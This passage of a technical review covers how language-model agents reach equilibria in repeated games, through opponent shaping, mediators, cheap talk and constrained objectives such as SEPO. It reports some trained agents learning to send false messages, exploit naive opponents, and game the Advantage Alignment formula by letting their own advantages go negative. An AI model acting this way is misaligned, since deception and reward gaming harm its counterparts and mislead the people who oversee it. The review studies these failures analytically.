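$$\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} J^2\big)\,\nabla_{\theta^2} J^1$$

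The matrix in brackets shows how player 1's weights change the direction of the opponent's update. The last factor is how much player 1 gains when the opponent's weights change.

A simple case shows what the extra term does. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability $q$ in every round of a long prisoner's dilemma. Player 1 cooperates with probability $r$ after the partner cooperates, and always defects after the partner defects. Their average payoffs per round are

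$$u_1 = 1 + 4q - rq - rq^2, \qquad u_2 = 1 - q + 4rq - rq^2$$

When $q$ and $r$ are both 1/2, the slope of $u_1$ with respect to $r$ is −0.75. If player 1 is a naive learner, it therefore becomes less reciprocal, because it treats $q$ as fixed and returning the partner's cooperation loses it points. But the slope of the partner's payoff with respect to $q$ is $3r - 1$, so the partner learns to cooperate only if $r$ is above 1/3. Once player 1 lowers $r$ below 1/3, the partner learns to defect.

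LOLA takes this into account by adding an extra term. Raising $r$ by one unit adds 3 to the partner's slope, and raising $q$ by one unit is worth 3 to player 1, so the term is $9\eta$. With a step size of 0.1, the term is 0.9, which outweighs the −0.75, and player 1 becomes more reciprocal. With a step size of 0.05, it is only 0.45, and reciprocity still declines. LOLA models only one update ahead, so it misses benefits that build up over many updates.

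LOLA learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma with very small policies. But *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* points out that LOLA requires the opponent's learning rule, and that its estimates of second derivatives are very noisy. Piche and colleagues rule it out for language models because its complexity grows with the square of the number of weights. For two models with 7 billion weights each, the matrix of second derivatives would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Programs can multiply by such a matrix without storing it, but the estimates would still be noisy.

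### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues had developed for smaller networks. The method assumes that the opponent tends to choose actions with a higher expected return, so player 1 can influence the opponent by changing those returns, without modelling its weights. If the opponent does something that benefits player 1, player 1 can help it in later rounds, which increases the return from the original action.

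The method replaces player 1's advantage in round $t$ of the policy gradient with

$$C^1_t = A^1_t + \beta\,\delta\,A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \delta^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

- $A^1_t$ is player 1's ordinary advantage, counting payoffs from this round on.
- $A^2_t$ is the same quantity for the other player, so it is positive when player 1's action helped the other player and negative when it harmed it.
- The sum adds up player 1's advantages from earlier rounds, with more weight on recent ones. It is positive if the game has been going well for player 1.
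- $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term (it isn't the $\beta$ in GRPO's penalty for drift), and $\delta$ is the discount factor.

Suppose it is round 3, with $\delta = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the values for the prisoner's dilemma. The sum is 0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71 if player 1's advantages in rounds 1 and 2 were both +1, and −1.71 if they were both −1. Helping the other player has an advantage of −0.5 for player 1 and +1 for the other player, while harming the other player has advantages of +0.5 and −1.

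| Earlier rounds | Action in round 3 | Own advantage | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went well | Helps the other player | −0.5 | +0.77 | +0.27 |
| Went well | Harms the other player | +0.5 | −0.77 | −0.27 |
| Went badly | Helps the other player | −0.5 | −0.77 | −1.27 |
| Went badly | Harms the other player | +0.5 | +0.77 | +1.27 |

The update makes helping more likely after a good history, even though helping lowers the agent's own reward, and makes retaliation more likely after a bad one. Ordinary GRPO, which uses only the own-advantage column, would reinforce harm after either history.

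The formula needs no second derivatives, and training took about as long as ordinary GRPO, at 6 hours per run for the prisoner's dilemma and 48 for Trust-and-Split on one graphics processor. But if $\beta$ is too small, the agents learn greedy play, and if it is too large, they can exploit the formula by letting their own advantages go negative, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. Piche and colleagues used the smallest value that reliably moved each game away from greedy play, which ranged from 0.5 to 2. A developer would have to repeat that search for a new game and know what greedy play looks like there.

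### Results for language models

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents learned tit-for-tat. They cooperated with each other and lost little more than the first round against a player who always defects.

In Split No-Comm, the bargaining game with hats, books and balls, the agents averaged 109.8 points per round. The rules imply an average of 127.5 for full cooperation and 82.5 for two players who always ask for everything. The agents therefore earned about 86% of the full-cooperation score, but greedy play already earns 65%, so they closed about 61% of the gap between greedy play and full cooperation.

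The averages also obscure failed runs. Piche and colleagues count six of eight random seeds as successes. In each of the two bargaining games, two runs ended at the greedy payoff, and one prisoner's dilemma run became unstable. In the failed runs, the probabilities the program computed when generating text stopped matching those it computed when training on it. The updates then degraded the models' language until the models often broke the required answer format. This looks more like an engineering problem than a flaw in the idea, but it isn't rare. All three runs with another model, Olmo3, diverged.

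In Trust-and-Split, where players also exchange messages about their hidden hands, the agents responded to their partner's recent behaviour. In one sample game, the partner asked for all ten coins despite holding the lower hand. The agent did the same in the next round, then returned to sharing once the partner did. In Split No-Comm, retaliation sometimes lasted longer and resembled grim trigger, so a single misunderstanding could end cooperation for the rest of the game.

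Piche and colleagues then froze the trained agents and trained new agents against them in Trust-and-Split, each to maximize its own reward. The same kind of training had taught a model to exploit GPT-5 nano, but here the new agents learned to cooperate, because that is the best response to a partner that retaliates. This is much better evidence of robustness than a match against a fixed defector, since the new agents could adapt to the agents they were trained against.

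However, the six target agents were those with the highest joint payoffs, so the test initially left out the failed runs. It shows how robust the method is when training succeeds, but not how often a developer would end up with a robust agent. (A later version of the paper reports the test over eight seeds.) A stronger attacker might also find a profitable lie that these learners missed.

Rewarding every agent with the sum of the payoffs is a simpler way to get cooperation, but it leaves the agents easy to exploit. In Trust-and-Split, these cooperators earned 17.5 per round against greedy agents trained on their own reward, while the greedy agents earned 50.6. The cooperators would have done better by being greedy too, since two greedy agents average 27.5 against each other.

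The prisoner's dilemma shows why training on the sum of both players' rewards makes agents so easy to exploit. Against a defector, cooperating brings the pair 0 + 5 = 5 points, while defecting brings only 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent trained on the sum keeps cooperating. Advantage Alignment avoids this because it reinforces helping the other player only after the game has gone well for the agent itself. However, its agents partly exploited partners who cooperated unconditionally.

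### Shaping for one's own benefit

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tests what happens when only one player shapes the other. Its method, ShapeLLM, organises training into trials of five games with 20 rounds each. The opponent is a naive learner that updates its weights after every game. The shaper updates only after all five, to raise its total reward over the trial, so it can benefit in later games from what the opponent learned in earlier ones. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of past outcomes, such as how often both players cooperated. The shaper does not need to know the opponent's weights or learning rule.

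Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and each move was a single token. The table gives average payoffs per round after training:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
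| Prisoner's dilemma with a changed payoff for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the stag hunt, 90% of naive pairs settled on hare, but every run with a shaper settled on stag. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the opponent learned to cooperate with a shaper that almost always defected, and earned less than it would have from mutual defection. The shaper cooperated often at first, then much less, held that lower rate steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly stopped cooperating. The opponent probably failed to recover because a policy that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it gets little evidence that defecting would earn it more.

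The shaper also exploited opponents that started out less cooperative. When the opponent initially cooperated about 25% of the time, the shaper had to reward it for longer but still ended up with 3.98 to the opponent's 0.07.

The shaper pursued its own payoff in every game. In the stag hunt, its best outcome was also the opponent's best, so both gained. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation emerged only after the experimenters changed the shaper's payoffs to make cooperation by both players the shaper's best outcome. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, but this shifted the equilibrium so that the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects. Piche and colleagues' cooperators had the same weakness.

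These results make it misleading to call opponent shaping a safety method without saying whose objective it serves. It gives an agent influence over other learners, which a developer could use to establish cooperation or to exploit a competitor's system. Opponents can't train a model with frozen weights from one game to the next, but they could shape an agent that a company retrains on logs of past negotiations. Piche and colleagues' robustness test doesn't cover this risk, because they froze their agents before the attackers started learning.

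Neither method counts people outside the game. Between competing sellers, Advantage Alignment would reinforce returning a rival's favour by keeping prices high.

### Mediators and payments

A third party may be able to select an equilibrium without retraining the players. *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games* (Liu, Riemer and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a controller that learns when to intervene in repeated games between language models. The controller has no access to the players' internals. Its reward is a measure of welfare, so whoever runs it and defines welfare decides what counts as a good outcome.

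On classic two-player games, the learned controller achieved higher welfare than never intervening or always intervening. It roughly matched hand-written mediators of middling quality without game-specific tuning, and learned to intervene only where the models coordinated badly. But it beat the best hand-written mediator only under the prompts that suited it best, and it transferred poorly between prompts. Poor transfer is a serious limitation for a marketplace, where each company writes its own agent's prompt.

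Liu and colleagues also tested competition between sellers who set prices, where the choice of welfare measure could reverse the mediator's effect on prices. Rewarding a controller for the sellers' combined profit would give it an incentive to keep prices up, while including buyers in the measure would give it an incentive to bring them down.

A mediator can also offer payments. In the stag hunt with the payoffs used earlier, suppose it promises 2 points to anyone who hunts stag alone. If the partner hunts stag, hunting stag earns 4 and hunting hare earns 3. If the partner hunts hare, hunting stag now earns 2 and hunting hare earns 1. Stag is better in both cases, so both players choose it and the mediator never has to pay.

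This is harder in games with several stages, because the mediator sees players' moves but not what they would have done in situations that never arose. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) proves that a mediator that sees only the actual moves and has a constant limit on its payments per round can't steer such games in general, even when the target is the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The result doesn't rule out schemes in which the limit can grow as long as average payments shrink.

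Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, remove the assumption that the mediator knows what the players want. Their mediator learns this from observed outcomes while it steers, using payments and private recommendations that coordinate the players as in a correlated equilibrium. After $T$ rounds, the shortfall from the mediator's preferred outcome shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$ and the average payments in proportion to $T^{-1/8}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, and halving the average payment takes about 256 times as many. The players or the public may not share the mediator's preference. These theorems assume idealised learners, and it is unclear whether a language model would respond to payments in the same way.

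### Randomness as a selection rule

Agents with a shared goal can still fail to coordinate. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a main reason teams of language models often do no better than one strong model that makes several attempts. One agent may expect to divide the task while another expects a debate. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but training can swing between the two or drift from one to the other.

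Xie and colleagues reward each agent for randomising, which makes its choices random in much the same way as in Gonzales and colleagues' equilibrium. An agent chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$, where $Q(a)$ is the action's expected return. A higher temperature $\alpha$ makes its choices more random. They prove that there is only one equilibrium if every agent's temperature exceeds a measure of how strongly the agents' incentives depend on one another.

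A unique equilibrium can still be a bad one. In the stag hunt, if the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, hunting stag earns $2q - 1$ more than hunting hare. At a temperature of 0.25 there are three equilibria, where both players hunt stag about 98%, 50% or 2% of the time. At 0.5 or above, the randomness leaves only the 50% equilibrium, where each player averages 2 points instead of the 4 they would get if both always hunted stag.

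The developer controls the selection here by setting the temperatures and designing the prompts or training. One version of DICE leaves the models frozen and learns to choose from a limited set of prompt adjustments. On reasoning and planning benchmarks, it was on average 4.3 percentage points more accurate than comparable prompting methods. A second version fine-tunes the models and did 8.5 points better than comparable fine-tuning methods. These gains are useful for a team with a shared goal, but they don't show that the method would help rival negotiators reach a fair agreement. Xie and colleagues also say their uniqueness condition can be too strict for large language models, so they treat it mainly as a design principle.

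### Letting the players talk

Letting players talk leaves the choice of equilibrium to them. Economists call messages cheap talk when they are non-binding and sending them doesn't directly affect payoffs. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) took four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and, without training them further, let them exchange one sentence before each move. The models played ten-round versions of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, under six descriptions of the situation.

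The main measure was how often a player changed its action from one round to the next, which fell on average from 63.8% to 18.9%. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, 71 became significantly more stable and 5 less stable.

A player can be stable and still play badly, since one who always hunts hare never switches. The joint outcomes are therefore more informative:

| | Without messages | With messages |
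|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 42.2% | 72.3% |
| Both hunted stag | 55.9% | 82.5% |
| Average stag hunt payoff (maximum 5) | 3.38 | 4.37 |

Most of the improvement came from Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, which switched actions almost every round when they couldn't send messages. Messages raised their average stag hunt payoffs by 1.96 and 1.81 points. The gains for Gemma 2 and Falcon 3 were only 0.15 and 0.02, partly because these models already chose stag most of the time.

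Some of the effect may have little to do with the messages' content. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games with different text before each move and calculated how likely the model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered this probability by 12.9 percentage points, while unrelated sentences about the sky and grass lowered it by 7.4. But when the researchers presented the same sentences as a message from the partner, Qwen became more likely to switch.

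Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, found that a one-word communication channel raised cooperation in a four-player stag hunt from 0% to 48.3%. A curriculum of progressively more complex games lowered payoffs by 27.4% in a public-goods game with punishment. Examples from games where defection is the equilibrium seemed to make the agents pessimistic about cooperating.

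It's less clear that cheap talk would survive training on task reward. A hunter who plans to hunt hare still gains by promising to hunt stag, because it earns 3 instead of 1 if its partner believes the promise, so the promise is weak evidence of what the hunter will do. In Trust-and-Split, models trained against partners that believed their messages learned to send false ones, and partners that learn from this would have reason to ignore the messages.

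### Choosing incentives for a population of models

A platform that hosts many agents can influence their equilibrium by changing what it rewards. In *LLM Active Alignment*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) model social media accounts run by language models, which choose how much weight to give the views of different groups. In their model, an account gains by appealing to larger groups and loses by mixing conflicting views or resembling other accounts. The platform's ranking and recommendation rules determine how much each factor matters.

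For example, suppose two accounts each choose between a majority of 80% of users and a minority of 20%. Leaving aside the penalty for conflicting views, the reward for audience size has a weight of 2 and the penalty for resembling the rival has a weight of 1. If the rival serves the majority, an account earns $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$ by also serving it and $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ by serving the minority, so both accounts ignore the minority. If the platform doubles the penalty for resemblance, copying the rival earns −0.4, and one of the accounts does better by serving the minority.

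Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in larger cases. Stronger diversity incentives made it much rarer for a group to be excluded, which they defined as having an equilibrium weight below 5%. In one dataset divided by personality trait, even the largest group almost disappeared when the platform penalised inconsistency heavily, because that group's answers conflicted most with the others'.

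Wang and colleagues also report more exclusion with reasoning models. Exclusion occurred in 4.5% of the incentive settings they tried for one 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, compared with 0.5% for a similar model without reasoning. To get these figures, they fine-tuned each model to imitate the different groups, measured how much the imitations disagreed, and put the results into a formula for the equilibrium. The models never chose whom to serve, so the difference concerns how they imitate people and doesn't show that reasoning makes an agent decide to ignore anyone.

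Sometimes one model advises many people who then deal with each other. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) finds that in a social dilemma, the model with more clients recommends cooperation and the model with fewer recommends defection. Suppose people meet at random, with standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and the first model advises 70% of them while the second advises the rest. The first model's clients mostly meet each other, so recommending defection would hurt them. The second model's clients mostly meet cooperators, so they gain by defecting. At equilibrium, the first model's clients average $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$ points and the second model's average $0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 1 = 3.8$.

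In coordination games, the larger model's clients do better because they are more likely to meet someone following the same advice. These are also calculated equilibria that assume each developer wants the highest average payoff for its own clients. In the dilemma, users would have a reason to switch to the smaller model. If enough users switched to make it the larger one, the two models would swap roles.

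## How are safety penalties and constraints built into the training objective?

A platform can change what agents earn from each other, while a developer who trains a single agent can change its training objective so that it benefits less from gains that harm others or leave it open to attack. The developer can either subtract a penalty for the harm from the agent's reward or add a constraint that limits the harm.

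### Prices and limits

Take exploitability as the harm. If $u(\pi)$ is a policy's average payoff and $e(\pi)$ its exploitability, a penalty with a fixed weight $\lambda$ gives the objective

$$\max_\pi\ u(\pi) - \lambda\, e(\pi)$$

and a constraint with a limit $d$ gives

$$\max_\pi\ u(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad e(\pi) \le d$$

The penalty weight sets how much extra payoff is needed to offset an increase in exploitability. Arumugam and colleagues use a weight of 2.4 in the prisoner's dilemma for their method, Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization (SEPO). An increase of 0.5 in exploitability then lowers the objective by 1.2 points, so any payoff gain above 1.2 more than offsets it, in a game where mutual cooperation has a payoff of 3. A large enough payoff can therefore offset any level of exploitability, whereas a limit of $d$ rules out exploitability above $d$ regardless of payoff.

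Training can enforce a limit by adjusting the weight as it goes. The adjustable weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, and the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ u(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(e(\pi) - d\big)$$

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, explain why this works. If a policy exceeds the limit, raising $\lambda$ makes its score as low as we like, so only policies within the limit are worth choosing. In practice, the program alternates between improving the policy at the current weight and updating the weight with a step size $\eta$:

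$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(e(\pi) - d)\big)$$

With a limit of 0.1, a step size of 0.2 and an exploitability of 0.6, the weight rises by 0.1. It keeps rising until exploitability drops to the limit, and falls if exploitability goes below the limit. The developer has to decide how much harm is acceptable, but doesn't have to guess which weight will keep harm to that level.

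A multiplier can also reach compromises that a fixed weight misses. Suppose a cautious policy earns 2 with exploitability 0, a bold one earns 3.5 with exploitability 1, and the limit on exploitability is 0.2. The bold policy scores higher at any weight below 1.5 and the cautious one at any weight above it, so no fixed weight singles out a particular mix of the two. If exploitability averages across games, as it does against a fixed list of opponents, the best choice within the limit is to play the bold policy in 20% of games and the cautious one in the rest, for an average payoff of 2.3.

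A multiplier would rise while the agent played boldly and fall while it played cautiously, crossing 1.5 repeatedly. Over all of training, the agent would play boldly about 20% of the time, but the final policy could be either the bold one or the cautious one. Training the policy against the multiplier is a zero-sum game, so the two can cycle, as two players can in self-play.

Multipliers also need a limit that the agent can meet. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) states the usual condition, Slater-type regularity, which roughly means that some policy satisfies every limit with some margin. If no policy can satisfy the limit, the multiplier grows without bound and the penalty gradually outweighs the payoff.

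### What SEPO penalises

SEPO uses fixed weights. Its objective subtracts three penalties from the payoff:

$$J_{\text{SEPO}}(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda_e\, e(\pi) - \lambda_c\, c(\pi) - \lambda_x\, x(\pi)$$

Here $u$ is the agent's average payoff against a pool of mostly cooperative training partners, $e$ is an estimate of exploitability, $c$ is the risk of collusion and $x$ is the externality cost. Arumugam and colleagues estimate exploitability with a second pool, $\mathcal{E}$, of hostile opponents:

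$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|} \sum_{o \in \mathcal{E}} \big[u(o, \pi) - u_{\text{fair}}\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is what opponent $o$ earns against the agent, and $u_{\text{fair}}$ is a benchmark for ordinary play, which is 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. This estimate is an exploit-pool advantage, which covers only the opponents on the list. Measuring true exploitability would require the strongest possible opponent.

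The paper's results don't seem to use this formula. An always-defect player earns at most 5 per round, so its advantage over the benchmark of 3 can't exceed 2, but the paper reports values as high as 5. It also reports 0.625 for one model at every stage of training. Both values match always-defect's margin over its opponent, which is 5 per round against an unconditional cooperator and 0.625 per round against tit-for-tat (12 to 7 over eight rounds). The program therefore appears to measure how far the opponent outscored the agent.

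By either measure, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma can lower its exploitability penalty by always defecting. Suppose tit-for-tat is the only training partner, always-defect is the only hostile opponent, and $e$ is the gap in scores. A tit-for-tat agent scores 3 and its penalty is $2.4 \times 0.625 = 1.5$, leaving 1.5. An agent that always defects scores $12/8 = 1.5$ and has no penalty, so the two tie. The objective can therefore favor reciprocity over defection only through the other two penalties.

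The paper describes those penalties without giving formulas. The collusion penalty is the rate of harmful coordination with a partner from a third pool. In the auction, this partner bids low, so an agent that also bids low helps keep the price down. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner always cooperates, and the test is meant to reveal greed, which is closer to exploitation than to collusion.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the externality cost is the shortfall from the best possible joint payoff. In negotiation it is the rate of failed deals, and in the auction it is allocative inefficiency, which arises when the item goes to a bidder who values it less. The first two are losses to the players themselves. Allocative inefficiency doesn't depend on the price, so it excludes what a seller loses when two bidders take turns winning at low prices. For the purchasing agents in the introduction, the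 developer would need a separate measure of the cost to consumers.

### Opponents and weights

Arumugam and colleagues use five games, including an auction and two negotiations. In the auction, two bidders each value an item at 2 or 4 and bid 1, 2 or 3. The winner keeps its value minus its bid. In the simpler negotiation, both players demand a share of ten points at the same time and get nothing if the demands exceed ten. In the other, they divide three kinds of item whose values are private.

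| Game | Training partners | Hostile opponents | Collusive partner | $\lambda_e$, $\lambda_c$, $\lambda_x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Tit-for-tat, a more forgiving version, grim trigger, a mixed player | Always-defect, alternating defector | Always-cooperate | 2.4, 1.0, 1.8 |
| Auction | Truthful, conservative, shaded and adaptive bidders | Always bids high | Bids low | 1.2, 1.0, 1.8 |
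| Negotiation over ten points | Demands 5, 6 or 8, or concedes | Demands 7 or 8 | Demands 5 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.8 |
| Negotiation over items | Fair, tit-for-tat, conceding | Greedy, hardball | Fair | 3.0, 2.0, 1.8 |
| Kuhn poker | Near-equilibrium, tight, loose | Near-equilibrium, always-bet | None | 1.5, 0, 0 |

They rescale payoffs so that a weight should mean the same thing in every game, yet the exploitability weight ranges from 1.2 to 3.0. In both negotiations, they also halve the collusion weight when evaluating the trained model.

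The paper's table places several strategies in two pools, although the paper states that each belongs to exactly one because an overlap would send the model conflicting signals and nullify the safety gradient. In the simpler negotiation, the player who demands 8 is both a training partner and a hostile opponent, and the player who demands 5 is both a training partner and the collusive partner. The fair negotiator and the near-equilibrium poker player also appear twice.

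The poker pool is small enough that an agent could get a clean score against it and still have a real weakness. Suppose the agent, in the second seat, never bluffs. An opponent who notices can fold every queen when the agent bets, to gain 1/9 of a chip per hand over equilibrium play. A player at the exact equilibrium earns nothing extra from this mistake, because its payoff with a queen is the same whether or not the agent bluffs. The always-bet player never passes, so it gives the agent no chance to bluff after a pass.

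### One step of training

SEPO starts from a model that has already learned from examples of good play by supervised fine-tuning. For each training partner, the published algorithm then does the following:

1. The model plays extra games against the hostile and collusive pools. The program estimates the penalties from these games and adds them up: $P = \lambda_e e + \lambda_c c + \lambda_x x$.
2. The model plays $n$ games, or attempts, against the training partner. The program records the payoff $u_{t,r}$ in round $t$ of attempt $r$.
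3. The program subtracts $P$ from every payoff.
4. For each round, it subtracts the average over the attempts and divides by their standard deviation, which gives an advantage $A_{t,r}$ for the move in that round.
5. It updates the model with the clipped GRPO rule and a penalty for drift that applies only to tokens the model has made more likely than the reference model does.

The main text gives two attempts per partner, while the list of settings in the appendix gives four.

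Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty shared by every attempt cancels in ordinary GRPO. To fix this, they propose calculating advantages round by round and estimating the exploitability penalty separately for each attempt, but the published equations don't support either solution. The training program may differ from the equations, but checking this would require its code, which they promise to release on publication.

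### A shared penalty cancels in every round

In the algorithm, $P$ is the same for all attempts against a given partner. If $\bar{u}_t$ is the average payoff in round $t$, the numerator of the advantage is

$$(u_{t,r} - P) - (\bar{u}_t - P) = u_{t,r} - \bar{u}_t$$

The penalty disappears. The standard deviation doesn't change either, so the advantages are the same whether $P$ is zero or 100.

As published, the algorithm makes the same updates as it would with all three weights set to zero. The program compares attempts within a round, where all of them have the same $P$, so $P$ cancels out. Arumugam and colleagues argue that $P$ does not cancel out because payoffs differ between rounds. Payoffs do differ, but that doesn't affect comparisons within a round. Pooling all the rounds wouldn't help either, since $P$ is also the same in every round.

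Only the payoff in the current round remains, and this creates another problem. Suppose both attempts have cooperated with tit-for-tat so far. In round 3, the first defects and earns 5, while the second cooperates and earns 3, so the update reinforces the defection. In round 4, tit-for-tat responds by defecting against the first attempt, which now earns at most 1, while the second earns at least 3. But the program attributes this loss to the first attempt's move in round 4, so no later payoff counts against the defection in round 3.

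Ordinary GRPO with a single reward for the whole game would at least count the retaliation. The round-by-round version pushes the model towards the best move for a single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is always to defect. A model that learns to defect is also harder for an always-defect player to outscore, so measured exploitability can fall even if the penalty has no effect.

In the paper's prisoner's dilemma experiment, exploitability stayed at 0.33 ± 0.02 with one advantage per game and reached 0.312 ± 0.011 with one per round. The difference is no larger than the reported uncertainty. Even a large difference wouldn't show that the penalty was working, because switching to one advantage per round also changes how the model learns from its payoffs.

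### A separate estimate for each attempt adds noise

Elsewhere in the paper, Arumugam and colleagues write that they estimate exploitability afresh for each attempt. The penalty then differs within the group and no longer cancels. But the estimate $e_r$ comes from separate games against hostile opponents, while the update changes the probability of the moves $a_r$ that the model made against the training partner. For a given policy, chance in one set of games has nothing to do with chance in the other, so

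$$\mathbb{E}\big[e_r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_r)\big] = \mathbb{E}[e_r]\ \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_r)\big] = 0$$

The last factor is zero because the moves' probabilities add up to 1, so raising some lowers the others by the same total amount.

Two attempts show what happens. Suppose the first cooperated with the training partner and the second defected, and leave their payoffs aside. In its hostile games, each attempt is equally likely to get an estimate of 0.2 or 0.6, depending on luck. With a weight of 2.4, and before dividing by the standard deviation, the penalty adds the following to the advantages:

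| Estimates for attempts 1 and 2 | Attempt 1 (cooperated) | Attempt 2 (defected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | +0.48 | −0.48 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | −0.48 | +0.48 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

Some updates push the model toward cooperation and others toward defection, but on average they push it toward neither. The updates leave out the moves that made the model exploitable, so it gets no information about which moves those were.

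Dividing by the standard deviation makes this noise more harmful. Suppose the second attempt earned 0.5 more than the first. Without the penalty, its advantage would always be +1. In the second row of the table, the penalty lowers the second attempt's reward by 0.96 more than the first's, which outweighs its higher payoff and turns its advantage into −1. Its advantage stays at +1 in the other three rows, so the average falls to +0.5. The penalty has therefore halved the push towards the higher payoff without reducing exploitability.

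The appendix also describes refreshing the penalties every five steps, or sooner if the policy has drifted far enough. If the program reuses one estimate between refreshes, the penalty is again a shared constant and cancels out.

### Train on the hostile games

The remedy is to include the moves from the hostile games in the update. Let $b_t$ be the agent's move in round $t$ of such a game, $g$ the opponent's gain in that game, and $\bar{g}$ the average gain over a group of these games. The exploitability penalty should then contribute

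$$-\lambda_e\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (g - \bar{g})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Suppose the model plays two one-round games against an opponent that always defects. It cooperates in the first, so the opponent outscores it by 5, and defects in the second, so the gap is 0. The average gap is 2.5, so with a penalty weight of 2.4, cooperating gets an advantage of −6 and defecting gets +6. The update makes the model more likely to defect against this opponent, which reduces the opponent's gain.

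In a longer game, the model can't recognise a hostile opponent in round one, so penalising early cooperation with one makes it more suspicious of everyone. Its payoff against the training partners has to counteract this, so the program needs to keep the penalty and the payoff in proportion. If it normalised two hostile games separately from the other games and didn't reapply the weight, the advantages would be ±1 whether the weight was 2.4 or 0.1.

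A second remedy is to attach the penalty to text that determines how the agent plays against hostile opponents. For example, the model could write a plan and then follow it in both kinds of game. A plan that hostile opponents can exploit would get a worse score, and the update could make it less likely. The exploitability reward in VERGE works because the model writes out a complete strategy and the program scores that same strategy.

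In Kuhn poker, training with the corrected penalty is equivalent to ordinary training on task reward with hostile opponents in 60% of the games. Because the game is zero-sum, subtracting 1.5 times the hostile pool's average gain, as the published formula defines it, is the same as adding 1.5 times the agent's average payoff against that pool, apart from a constant. The training still produces only a best response to a fixed pool.

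### Combining several signals in GRPO

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies a further problem with adjustable multipliers in GRPO. If the program combines payoff and penalty before normalising, both are divided by the same standard deviation. Raising one multiplier increases that standard deviation, which reduces the contribution of every other term.

Suppose four attempts have payoffs of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and costs of 1, 0, 1 and 0, where a cost of 1 means the attempt broke a rule. The table shows how much each signal contributes to the advantages.

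| | Payoff, $\lambda = 1$ | Cost, $\lambda = 1$ | Payoff, $\lambda = 3$ | Cost, $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine, then normalise | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Normalise, then combine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Tripling the multiplier should triple the pressure against breaking the rule. But if the program combines payoff and costs before normalising them, the pressure rises by only a third and the payoff loses more than half its influence. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* therefore normalises them separately before combining them, which also made the multipliers more stable in practice.

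This doesn't help when every attempt in a group breaks the rule. All the costs are then 1 and cancel out, as SEPO's shared penalty does, however high the multiplier is. The model can learn to follow the rule only from groups in which at least one attempt follows it.

### Guarantees for cooperative teams

Some methods come with proofs that agents will stay within their limits. Gu and colleagues study teams in which agents share one reward but each has its own cost limits. Their method, Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), updates the agents one at a time in random order. Each agent takes the best small step that keeps its predicted costs within its limits, given the updates the others have already made.

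The proof relies on a bound on how much an agent's costs can rise. If the agents' policies change from $\pi$ to $\bar{\pi}$, agent $i$'s cost satisfies

$$J^i_{\text{cost}}(\bar{\pi}) \le J^i_{\text{cost}}(\pi) + L^i(\bar{\pi}^i) + \nu \sum_h D^{\max}_{\text{KL}}(\pi^h, \bar{\pi}^h)$$

Here $L^i$ is the change predicted from the agent's own new policy. The last term allows for errors in that prediction and grows with how far every agent's policy has moved. If each agent keeps the right-hand side within its limit, its cost stays within the limit too. Gu and colleagues prove that the team's reward then never falls and that no limit is broken at any step.

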